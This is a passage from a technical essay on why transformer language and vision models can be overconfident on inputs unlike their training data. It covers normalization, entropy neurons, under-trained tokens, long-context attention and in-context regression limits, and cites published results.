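Baroni and colleagues also found the altered models overconfident on texts without unseen tokens. They measured entropy, the average of −ln p over the model's own predicted probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and the expected calibration error rose to 0.034.

The paper gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the reported 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. The corrected figure is also similar to the 0.022 reported for the original GPT-2 XL. Calibration error therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, not the 18 calculated from the misprinted figure.

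The Medium figures compare the altered model with the original, so some of the change may come from the further training. The XL results separate the effect of the alteration from that of the training. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its mean loss would equal its mean entropy, so a mean loss above the mean entropy is a sign of overconfidence.

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Further training only | Normalization removed |
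|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Mean entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Further training alone lowered the entropy more than removing normalization did, and it accounts for most of the growing gap between loss and entropy. But calibration error rose only when normalization was removed, and only slightly. So on ordinary text, the effect of removing normalization from XL is small and depends on the measure. Medium's peak learning rate was also six times XL's, which may be one reason its entropy changed so much more.

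### Neurons that work through the normalization

A mechanism that depends on the final normalization may cause this overconfidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few hidden units in the last MLP block that have large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. They call these units entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons.

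These neurons add to the residual stream in directions that the readout maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, the readout turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and its effect is close to zero along about a dozen of the 768 directions. Adding a long vector in such a direction leaves the scores before normalization nearly unchanged. But it lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logit gaps shrink. The model becomes less confident, while its ranking of the tokens stays the same.

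To add such a direction to the toy network, suppose the features are (3, 4, n), the readout ignores the third, and the readout's other weights are ten times their original size. Without normalization, n has no effect on the confidence. With RMSNorm, the confidence falls from 0.970 at n = 0 to 0.825 at n = 10 and 0.543 at n = 100, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether real neurons work this way by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value and measuring how much the loss changed, both normally and with the final normalization's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the change in loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

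Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons make a language model's predictions less confident when a passage repeats earlier text. The model can predict the next token in such a passage by copying, but a confident prediction produces a large loss if the repetition stops. Lowering the confidence reduces that loss.

Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons in their altered models, with the same large weights, but replacing their activations with averages no longer had any effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, doing this to the three strongest neurons lowered the entropy by a little over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%.

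Three per cent of 2.86 is about 0.09, but the altered Medium model's entropy was lower by 0.33, so losing these three neurons can explain only about a quarter of the change. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three in the copy that kept its normalization brought its entropy to the altered model's level, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. In the original GPT-2 XL, disabling the top three had the opposite effect on confidence to the one seen in the smaller models. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence must have other causes as well.

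Confidence neurons also show that a longer vector can lower a transformer's confidence, the reverse of what happens in a ReLU classifier. Scaling an image can have the same effect. If the image's embedding points in a direction that the readout ignores, the class probabilities at that position approach an even split as α grows, provided the final normalization is RMSNorm and the readout has no bias. With LayerNorm, the learned bias β still contributes to the logits, so the probabilities approach values that don't depend on the image. However, training developed these directions for predicting familiar text, and nothing in the architecture makes the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs point along them.

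## What can "far from the data" mean when the input is text?

An image transformer's input can be scaled along a ray because pixel values are numbers. Text can't be scaled this way, so "far from the data" needs another meaning. It could mean vectors that no text produces, tokens that rarely appeared in training, nonsense, or extreme length. These affect confidence in different ways, and none reproduces the growth described in the ReLU theorem.

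### Twice a token is not a token

A tokenizer turns text into whole numbers, each of which picks out one row of the embedding table. The numbers only identify rows, so token 1,000 isn't a doubled version of token 500. Doubling a row gives a vector that almost certainly isn't in the table. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) call the rows the space of valid embeddings and point out that this space is finite.

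There are therefore finitely many inputs of any fixed length. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and processes up to 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different inputs of full length. The logits are finite for every one of these inputs, and softmax never turns finite logits into a probability of exactly 1, so the highest confidence over all of them is below 1. The same is true of a ReLU network that takes its input from a table.

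This maximum is of little use because it can be extremely close to 1. GPT-2 XL without layer normalization also has such a maximum, despite its enormous logit gaps. The cap from the final normalization is more useful because we can calculate it from the gain and the readout.

### Vectors that no text produces

Someone who types into a hosted chatbot can only choose rows of the embedding table, but someone who runs an open model can bypass it, because common software such as Hugging Face's library accepts vectors in place of tokens. Soft prompts, for example, are a few trainable vectors that a developer puts in front of the text and adjusts by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The architecture doesn't limit the length of these vectors, so α can grow for them.

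The effect depends on the position of the growing vector. A soft prompt comes first, and the model predicts the next token from the last position. As the soft prompt grows in a pre-norm model, the last position behaves like the class token of an image transformer, so the logits converge to a value that depends on every block. Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. In these models, scaling a soft prompt hardly changes even the first block's input, because RMSNorm gives almost the same output for a vector and its double.

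If the growing vector is at the last position, the logits approach the readout of the normalized embedding. We can estimate this limit for a model with tied embeddings, which uses one matrix for both its embedding table and its readout. Of the models examined in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), GPT-2, Gemma and Command R have tied embeddings, while Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 don't.

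Suppose every row has length 1, the gain is 1 and each vector has 768 numbers. The scaled token's own row gets a logit of √768, or 27.7. If the other 50,256 rows point in unrelated directions, their logits scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. The model predicts that the token will repeat, with a confidence within 10⁻⁷ of 1. Real rows vary in length and their directions are related, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows that embeddings from the table can produce confident predictions, while random directions spread probability almost evenly across the tokens.

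Marro and colleagues tested trained models on vectors outside the embedding table, though not on long ones. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into questions. As the share of bananas grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the mixture was red moved smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed yes. Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral favoured green when asked for the most common colour of mixtures near the middle. When the researchers asked for the word to be repeated, only words related to apples and bananas came up, so the mixture wasn't simply close to some third word.

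So language models can give sensible and confident answers about vectors they never encountered in training. However, every mixture lies on the line segment between two rows of the table and is never longer than the longer of the two. The experiment therefore doesn't test points outside the region that contains all the tokens, which a ray eventually reaches.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

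Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller collection of text than the training data. Some tokens are therefore common in the tokenizer's text but rare or absent in the training data. The best-known example is "_SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models behave so strangely that people began to call such tokens glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo call them under-trained and search the model's weights for them.

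Their method relies on a difference in how training updates the two matrices. A token's row in the embedding table gets a gradient only when the token appears in the input, so the row of a token that never appears stays at its small starting value or shrinks toward zero under weight decay. In the readout, every row changes at every training step, and the rows of tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction. Short rows in the embedding table and readout rows near that shared direction are therefore signs of an under-trained token.

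Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make a model produce almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% for every prompt. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. There were 67 in GPT-2 XL, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

A token can be common in one model's training text and rare or absent in another's. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B use closely related tokenizers, but Pythia had 14 confirmed under-trained tokens and OLMo had 178. Pythia was trained on the same collection of text used to build its tokenizer, while OLMo was trained on a different one. In GPT-2, the tab and nearly all other control characters appear untrained. This agrees with Baroni and colleagues' account of why GPT-2 XL failed on a few texts when its layer normalization was removed.

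When the two matrices are separate, an under-trained token has an unusually short vector, whereas the theorem concerns inputs far out along a ray. Normalization mostly cancels this difference in length before the first block. With ε = 10⁻⁵, RMSNorm brings a vector whose entries have a root mean square of 0.01 to 95% of full length, and one with 0.001 to 30%. The first block therefore receives a vector of fairly normal size in a roughly random direction. On the skip path the vector stays short, so the blocks' outputs soon outweigh it, and the prediction depends on what the trained blocks do with an arbitrary direction. No general argument establishes whether that prediction will be confident.

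Land and Bartolo's test doesn't settle this either, because it measures whether a model can produce the token, not how confident the model is after reading it. If the token's probability is below 1%, the rest could be on one other token or spread over thousands.

The closest evidence on confidence comes from rare tokens that a model generates itself. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of gibberish in the model's written reasoning, such as a stray Tibetan character in an otherwise coherent passage. Entropy rose sharply around these tokens, so the model was less confident than usual. Even there, the three most likely tokens had a median combined probability of 0.7. The sample is biased toward uncertain moments, because a model is more likely to pick a very improbable token when improbable tokens hold a lot of the total probability.

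### Nonsense text

A text can also be far from the data when all its tokens are common but their combination is meaningless. In the classic study, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tested models on answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study predates the use of transformers for these tasks.

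The shortened inputs averaged between one and a half and a little over two words. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In another, the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing", and confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Across the whole test, confidence dropped slightly on two tasks and rose on the third. When people saw only the shortened questions, their scores fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph task and from 76 to 41 on the picture task.

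Feng and colleagues took this as evidence of overconfidence, and for these inputs it clearly is. But the procedure searches for nonsense that keeps the original answer, so it doesn't measure how confident the models are on nonsense in general. The models also still had the intact paragraph or picture to base an answer on. In the picture example, "flower?" is a good hint that the question is about the flower.

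The ray-scaling argument doesn't explain these results, since the inputs became shorter and none of their vectors grew. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models never having been trained to be uncertain. They then trained the models further to give high-entropy predictions on shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. The number of words left after deletion rose from 2.3 to 5.0 on the paragraph task and by smaller amounts on the other two.

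*The Randomness Floor* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of seven current language models with an even split over the vocabulary, in 31,200 generations across five languages. The probabilities never came close to an even split, even when the prompt had no meaningful content.

This result does not by itself establish overconfidence. When the input gives no information about the answer, a classifier with ten balanced classes should assign them equal probability, but a language model should still favor common tokens. A language model that ignored the prompt and always predicted each token's overall frequency would be appropriately uncertain. If those frequencies had an entropy of 7, compared with 10.8 for an even split over GPT-2's vocabulary, the model's entropy would still be about 35% below the maximum. Showing overconfidence on nonsense would require comparing the predicted probabilities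 with how often the predictions come true, and random text gives no sensible standard for that.

### What one symbol can change in a long text

Length is the only direction in which text has no natural limit. Developers set a maximum length, but a model can often run on texts longer than any in its training data.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a single symbol's influence shrinks as a text gets longer. Changing one symbol other than the last in a text of n symbols changes the final vector at the last position by at most C/n, where C depends on the weights but not on n.

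In the proof, all attention scores lie between −A and A. No attention weight can then exceed e²ᴬ/(n − 1), because the other n − 1 positions each receive some of the total. In the first layer, the changed symbol therefore affects every other position by an amount of order 1/n. In the next layer, those positions average one vector that changed a lot, with a weight of order 1/n, and many vectors that changed by about 1/n each, with weights that add up to at most 1, so the result again changes by order 1/n. Because the number of layers doesn't depend on n, the change is still of order 1/n after the last layer. The proof also assumes that each layer's feedforward part is Lipschitz.

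Hahn applies this to tasks in which changing a single symbol can change the answer. One is parity, or telling whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer but barely changes a transformer's output when the string is long, so the transformer can't give the right answer with high confidence on every long string. Its average loss approaches that of guessing as strings get longer.

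The constant can be large. If A is 5, e²ᴬ is about 22,000, so the limit on the attention weights has no effect until the text is longer than that. Hahn cautions that the results don't necessarily reveal a practical limitation of real systems, and notes that a transformer can solve such a task up to any fixed length if its weights are large enough.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, reply with a simpler task, telling whether a string begins with a 1. They build a transformer that reads the answer at a marker in front of the string. Attention from the marker gives the first symbol a score of c and every other position a score of 0, and only the first symbol has a nonzero value. If n counts the symbols and the marker, the score for "begins with 1" is

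s = eᶜ / (eᶜ + n − 1) × (±½)

with a plus sign if the first symbol is a 1. The sign is right at every length, but s shrinks toward zero. The second column of the table gives the resulting confidence for c = 5 and a readout weight of 10.

| n | No normalization | Layer normalization, ε = 0 | Layer normalization, ε = 10⁻⁵ | Scores multiplied by ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.933 |
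| 1,000 | 0.656 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.924 |
| 100,000 | 0.502 | above 0.999 | 0.907 | 0.924 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.500 | above 0.999 | 0.506 | 0.924 |

Chiang and Cholak's first remedy is layer normalization. They add a layer that erases everything at the marker except s and −s, then normalizes the result. With ε = 0, this gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1) however small s is, so confidence no longer depends on input length. Hahn's proof doesn't cover this case because normalization without ε isn't Lipschitz. Every real implementation has a nonzero ε, though, and the fourth column shows that normalization then only delays the decline. Normalization helps an ordinary pre-norm model less, because its final vector also contains the last token's embedding and many other components. These keep the vector's norm large, so normalization doesn't magnify the shrinking part.

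The second remedy multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of n. With c = 1, the first symbol's weight is then n/(2n − 1), which never falls below one half. In experiments on this task, ordinary transformers that learned from strings of length 10 did barely better than guessing at length 1,000, while those with scaled scores were perfect. Scaling helped only modestly in machine translation, where models trained on short sentences and tested on long ones improved from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

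### A confident answer that ignores the evidence

In the table, the model becomes uncertain as the first symbol's influence fades, but only because every other position has a value of exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak doubt that training would ever produce exact zeros, and they also describe a flawed version in which each 1 has a value of +½ and each 0 has a value of −½.

Suppose the string is a 0 followed only by 1s, again with c = 5 and a readout weight of 10. At n = 10, the flawed model gives the correct answer with a confidence of 0.989. At n = 1,000, it wrongly answers that the string begins with a 1, with a confidence of 0.976, and at n = 100,000 its confidence in that answer rises to 0.993. As in the other model, the first symbol has lost its influence, but here the average of the remaining symbols strongly favors one answer.

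Hahn's result therefore limits how much the output can change but doesn't limit its confidence. A model that can't distinguish two long texts may give both the same confident answer, which may be wrong for at least one of them. On parity, such a model would have a higher average loss than guessing.

In a transformer without position information, a text that repeats one token a thousand times produces the same output as the token on its own, and therefore the same confidence, because attention is averaging identical vectors. Position information makes the vectors differ somewhat, so in real models the output can change with repetition.

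### Can length push confidence to 1?

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, attention must spread out as the text gets longer. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head over n tokens, every attention weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. If δ stays below a fixed bound as n grows, every token's weight therefore goes to zero.

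The argument that δ stays bounded starts from the fact that the rows of a finite table all fit inside some ball. Continuous functions and averages, like those in the blocks of a pre-norm transformer, keep bounded inputs bounded, so after any fixed number of layers all vectors are still in a bounded region, no matter how long the text is.

By the same reasoning, even a transformer without any normalization has logits that stay within a single bound for texts of every length, as long as its position vectors are bounded too. Its confidence therefore has an upper bound below 1 that holds for all texts, which is a stronger result than a maximum for each fixed length. A ReLU network has no such bound along a ray, because the inputs there grow without limit. As before, the transformer's bound may be far too close to 1 to matter in practice.

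Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models on a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over attention heads was 5.7 for Gemma 2B and 5.8 for Gemma 7B, and the maximums were 14.8 and 32.7. At δ = 5.7, no token can get more than about 7.5% of the attention in a text of 4,000 tokens. At 14.8, the bound allows a single token to hold all the attention in texts of up to 2.6 million tokens, and at 32.7 in texts of more than 10¹⁴. The theorem therefore constrains the average head at ordinary lengths, but the heads with the largest δ could still concentrate their attention on one token in any text that anyone is likely to use.

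Normalization contributes to the effect because it fixes the lengths of the vectors. The spread of the attention scores can't exceed a product of those lengths and the size of the query and key weights, so only larger weights can then make attention sharper. As a partial remedy, Veličković and colleagues sharpen the softmax at test time when a head's attention is too spread out.

### Long texts begin to look alike

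If attention averages over more tokens, its output should vary less from one text to another. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured this in Llama 3.2 1B. They fed the model 100 texts of each length and, for each length, computed the standard deviation of one entry of the first layer's attention output.

For random tokens without position information, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√n, as it does for an average of n independent numbers, so texts a hundred times longer differed about a tenth as much. This is slower than Hahn's 1/n, which applies to texts that differ in only one token, because these texts differed in every token. The decline was still clear with position information and for real sentences, whose tokens are far from independent.

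Li and colleagues also trained small one-layer models to pick the item with the largest value from sets of up to 16 items. Models with and without normalization of the attention output both scored 99.6% on sets of 16. On sets of 4,096, accuracy fell to 49.2% with normalization and 44.2% without it. Even with normalization, each entry of the output varied less as inputs grew longer, so long inputs still looked more alike than short ones.

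The Llama measurement covers only the first layer, where the skip path carries the last token's embedding without shrinking it, while the contribution from the rest of the text approaches a fixed average. If later layers behaved the same way, the prediction after a very long random text would depend mainly on the last token and the general mix of tokens before it. That prediction could be vague or confident. For example, after "New", the model might give "York" a high probability whatever came earlier.

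### Strings that fix the answer

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) shows how to prove that a particular string "overwhelms" a trained model. This means that the model's most likely next token stays the same no matter what text, up to a given length, comes between the string and a fixed last token.

Their algorithm first calculates an upper bound W on how much any logit can change when the free text changes. It then runs the model on one example and measures the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is more than 2W, the top token remains the top token whatever the free text is, because its logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W. With W = 1.5, for instance, a gap of 3.2 is enough.

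The proof requires the model's top token to be fixed, but it doesn't require the model to be confident in that token. If W is 0.01, a lead of 0.03 is enough, and the top two tokens can then have almost equal probabilities. If W is 5, the lead has to exceed 10, so in the example that the algorithm checks, the top token is at least 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up. An overwhelmed model can therefore be anywhere from undecided to nearly certain.

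In practice the method works only for single-layer models. Stambler and colleagues say their bounds become too loose to be useful in deeper ones. Their experiments used fixed strings of up to 500 tokens and let the free text vary only in the order of its tokens, which makes the proof easier. They also prove that if the fixed string repeats often enough, the model's output converges to one that doesn't depend on the free text, so length alone can make the model insensitive to that text.

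Hahn proved a related result for hard attention, the sharpest possible kind. For any transformer that uses it, one can fix a small share of a long string's symbols so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the string is. The rest, which make up most of the string, have no effect because the attention goes to the fixed symbols.

### Sharpening attention as the text grows

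Several current models multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with the input length n, as Chiang and Cholak proposed. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, lists Qwen and SWAN-GPT among the designs that use a factor proportional to ln n. It lists YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, as using one proportional to (ln n)².

They analyse a simplified attention layer in which the cosine similarity between any two different tokens is the same number ρ. If the factor is g · ln n, each token's weight on itself is

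n^g / (n^g + (n − 1) · n^(gρ))

and the outcome depends on whether g is above or below 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 2. For n = 1,000, a token gives itself 3% of its attention at g = 1, 50% at g = 2 and 97% at g = 3. Below the threshold, a longer text pushes attention toward a plain average, and all tokens move closer together. Above it, each token eventually attends only to itself and learns nothing from the others. Both extremes make the output insensitive to the rest of the text.

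*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the tokens differently and arrives at a different rule. It keeps the query fixed and places the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions, and the critical factor then grows like n^(2/(d − 1)). In three dimensions the factor is proportional to n. In 128 dimensions it grows by only 12% as n goes from a thousand to a million, while ln n doubles. Bruno and colleagues attribute such differences to the geometry of the competing keys, not to a contradiction between theories. In real text the keys may occupy far fewer dimensions than their vectors have components, so it is hard to tell from a model's design which rule applies.

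At the critical factor, a few of the closest keys keep substantial shares of the attention. Below it, every key's share goes to zero, and above it, the closest key gets all the attention. The head's output approaches the same vector in all three cases, provided the factor grows without limit. As a random text gets longer, its nearest keys get closer to the query, so the head outputs almost the same value whether it attends only to the nearest key or averages over many near ones. Sharper attention therefore doesn't make the output more sensitive to a long random context in this model. The readout gives the limiting vector a fixed confidence, which can be low or high.

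## What has been measured in transformers on inputs unlike their training data?

We can multiply a transformer's input by any factor only if the input consists of real numbers, such as pixel values, laboratory measurements or time series values. The most direct evidence about rays therefore comes from small transformers that predict numbers, and we need a different kind of evidence for language models.

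### Multiplying an image

A photograph whose largest pixel value is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 and remain a valid image, because valid pixel values stop at 1. The model accepts any numbers, so a test can use larger factors.

Most pipelines then subtract an average μ from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation s. Multiplying the image by α before this step gives (αx − μ)/s, where the subtracted part acts like a bias, while multiplying after it gives α(x − μ)/s, which is a different ray. If μ is 0.485, a grey value of 0.3 gets brighter along the first ray as α grows and darker along the second, so the same photograph can have two different ray limits. If the pipeline divides each image by its own largest value, α cancels before the image reaches the model.

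The patch embedding that follows is linear, so the factor α passes straight through it.

There seems to be no published test that multiplies images by a growing α and feeds them to a vision transformer. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on convolutional networks in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They multiplied images of uniform noise by 10,000 and set a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary test images passed. On all five datasets, 99.4% to 100% of the scaled noise images also passed when the networks had standard training. Moving noise images 10,000 units in a random direction gave almost the same result.

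Rashid and colleagues remark that networks with layer normalization don't have this problem, because everything after such a layer stays bounded. The remark holds for a prediction read from the patches of a pre-norm transformer only if the transformer also has a final normalization. Even then, bounded confidence can exceed the threshold, so a transformer could fail this test even if its logits had stopped growing long before α reached 10,000.

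A better test would record the gap between the two highest logits, since confidence soon rounds to 1. It would measure this gap at values of α from 1 to a million in two vision transformers that average their patches before the readout, one with a final normalization and one trained without it. The gap should eventually grow tenfold each time α does in the model without the final normalization, and level off in the other at a value we can calculate in advance from the embedding, the gain and the readout. If the models read a class token instead, the gap should level off in both. Repeating the test with pixels clipped to the valid range, as Hein and colleagues did for ReLU networks, would show whether these effects matter for real images.

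The closest evidence for vision transformers comes from much smaller changes to the input. In many classifiers, confidence rises as an image moves away from the boundary between two classes. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that this trend does not hold for transformers, based on moving images along the direction an adversarial attack would use and along a random direction perpendicular to it. This is evidence against a simple link between distance and confidence near the data, but it provides little evidence about the limit of a ray.

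### Forecasts that scale with their input

Forecasting models have to handle series of very different sizes, such as one shop's sales and a country's electricity use. Many forecasting transformers therefore divide each series x by a measure of its own scale, s(x), such as the mean absolute value. They apply the network g to the result and multiply the forecast by the same number:

F(x) = s(x) · g(x / s(x))

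Multiplying the series by α also multiplies s(x) by α, so the network receives the same input as before and F(αx) = αF(x). If the forecast for the series 2, 4, 6 is 8, then the forecast for 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 is 8,000, whatever the network's weights are.

The forecast grows without limit as α increases, but the model doesn't become more certain. If it gives a range of 7 to 9 for the first series, it gives 7,000 to 9,000 for the second, which is the same uncertainty relative to the forecast. If it instead assigns probabilities to fixed bins of the rescaled values, those probabilities don't change with α.

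If only the last value grows, as in the series 1, 1, 1, 1, α, the mean absolute value is (4 + α)/5, so after division the last value approaches 5 and the others approach zero. No rescaled value can exceed the number of values in the series, so the network's input is bounded. In a series of 500 values, though, a spike can come close to 500 after rescaling, which may be far outside the training range.

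### Regression from examples in the prompt

In-context regression tasks give a transformer a list of inputs with their function values, followed by a new input called the query. The transformer predicts the function's value at the query. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to infer the function from the examples. Because the inputs and outputs are real numbers, we can scale either one.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on linear functions of 20 variables. They kept the examples fixed and moved the query along a ray. The prediction followed the correct line near the typical training distance. Error rose little when they doubled the query or shrank it by a factor of up to 16, and it rose slowly outside that range.

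They also scaled whole prompts. The table gives the squared error after 40 examples, normalized so that always predicting zero on the unscaled prompts has an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, makes no error at any scale.

| Factor | All inputs scaled | Function's weights scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
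| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

Shrinking the inputs by a factor of 3 also did a lot of damage, so increasing their size isn't the only change that causes it. Shrinking makes the position vectors and biases a larger share of each embedding, which also takes the model outside its training conditions.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, on functions of the form ax + b. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* reports that under larger shifts, every model's predictions stayed within limits, called boundary values, however large the correct answer was. These limits were often near the largest and smallest function values in training, and the researchers conjectured that the models had memorized those extremes.

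In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found the same behaviour for polynomials of degree 1 to 6 and linked it to the final normalization. They proved that a final LayerNorm or RMSNorm followed by a continuous readout bounds the predictions on all inputs, and noted that the inner normalizations alone do not.

This bound doesn't explain why predictions settle at particular values, as Naim and colleagues acknowledge, but the ray limit of a pre-norm transformer does. The model reads its prediction at the query's own position. If a linear encoder turns the query x into xa + c, the final residual vector is xa plus something bounded, and after normalization only the direction of a and the sign of x remain. With LayerNorm, the two limits are therefore

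B⁺ = b + k and B⁻ = b − k

where b and k depend only on the encoder, the final normalization and the readout. The examples in the prompt have no influence on either limit. This agrees with the experiments, in which predictions settled at the same two values regardless of the examples or the correct answer.

Naim and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to attention depending less and less on the examples as the query grows. That may happen, but convergence doesn't require it, because even if attention kept using every example, its contribution would stay bounded while xa grew.

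The formula also removes the need to invoke memorized extremes as an explanation. To fit its training data, a model needs a readout that can reach the largest targets, and nothing in training pushes it much further. The highest prediction therefore tends to lie near the training maximum, but the ray limit can lie elsewhere. Naim and colleagues measured limits of −0.389 and 0.146 for a linear-function model with a nonlinear encoder and readout, whose training targets ranged from −2 to 2.

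*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that when very wide ReLU networks without normalization are trained by gradient descent, their predictions approach a straight line along every ray.

### Removing the final normalization from a regression model

If only the final normalization prevented correct extrapolation, a model trained without it should extrapolate correctly. Naim and colleagues trained models with and without it on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients drawn from −σ to σ. The table shows the mean squared error for linear functions. The last row is the expected error of always predicting zero, 4σ²/9.

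| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With final normalization | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Trained without it | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Both models were nearly perfect within the training range, but at σ = 10 they were only moderately better than predicting zero. In a related test, Naim and colleagues multiplied all the function values in a prompt by α, which should also multiply the prediction by α. Both models' predictions grew much more slowly than α.

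The inner normalizations can explain this. Scaling the function values makes their embeddings grow, but the query's embedding stays the same size. The query position is like a class token attending to patches whose embeddings grow, and its output levels off with or without a final normalization. Attention receives only normalized vectors, so large function values become hard to tell apart. If a value y enters as the pair (y, 1), RMSNorm turns 1 into (1, 1), but it turns 10 and 100 into the similar pairs (1.407, 0.141) and (1.414, 0.014).

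Naim and colleagues propose attention itself as the second obstacle, but concentrated attention is unlikely to be the main cause. When they moved queries outside the training range, the number of positions that effectively shared the first layer's attention fell, to about 1.8 for queries from −9 to 9. Flattening the attention didn't help, either in a trained model or from the start of training. Models with linear attention and several other variants failed in the same way. The inner normalizations may still be the main cause.

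Transformers can also fail on unfamiliar inputs that are no larger than their training inputs. Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs from 0 to 1, and it failed on inputs from −1 to 0. Training on inputs and coefficients from −5 to 5 reduced the error at σ = 10 to 1.61 but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.01, about a thousand times that of the original model.

They also tried the forecasters' method of dividing a prompt's function values by their own scale, then multiplying the prediction by that scale. Error rose to 0.10 at σ = 1 but fell far outside the training range. Under this method, multiplying the coefficients by σ multiplies every prediction and error by σ, so the mean squared error should be about 0.10σ². That is 0.9 at σ = 3, worse than the 0.62 in the table, and 10 at σ = 10, much better than the 27.06 in the table.

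The paper lists this among the changes that don't remove the failure, but that seems too harsh. The error relative to the size of the targets no longer depends on σ, so the sudden decline should disappear, leaving a model that is fairly inaccurate at every scale.

### More variables, and tables of data

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions for small data tables by reading the labelled rows as a prompt. Naim and colleagues trained a similar model, not TabPFN itself, on artificial data. In each prompt, the function to learn was a randomly generated ReLU network with ten input variables.

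The errors here are relative to always predicting zero, which scores 1. The model already had an error of 0.229 on data like its training data. Multiplying the function values by 10 raised the error to 0.792. The error rose faster when the range of the inputs was widened, reaching 0.768 at three times the training range.

They then kept 40 examples fixed and moved the query outward along each of the ten axes in both directions. Predictions varied a lot near the training data but settled at finite values far from it. These values differed between axes and between the positive and negative directions, as we would expect if the limit depends on the direction of the normalized embedding. With a linear encoder and readout, the formula for B⁺ and B⁻ also implies that the midpoint of the two limits should be the same on all ten axes, because b is the same for every axis. Anyone with the trained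 model could check this.

These are regression models, so none of the experiments measured softmax confidence. But a regression output is computed from the final vector in the same way as a single logit. The results therefore support the claim that a final normalization stops logits from growing along a ray, at least in small transformers.

### Do predictions become more cautious under realistic shifts?

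Photographs from a different camera or reviews by new customers can be unlike the training data without being larger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that on such inputs, predictions tend to move toward a constant, often close to the one that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, the loss-minimizing constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

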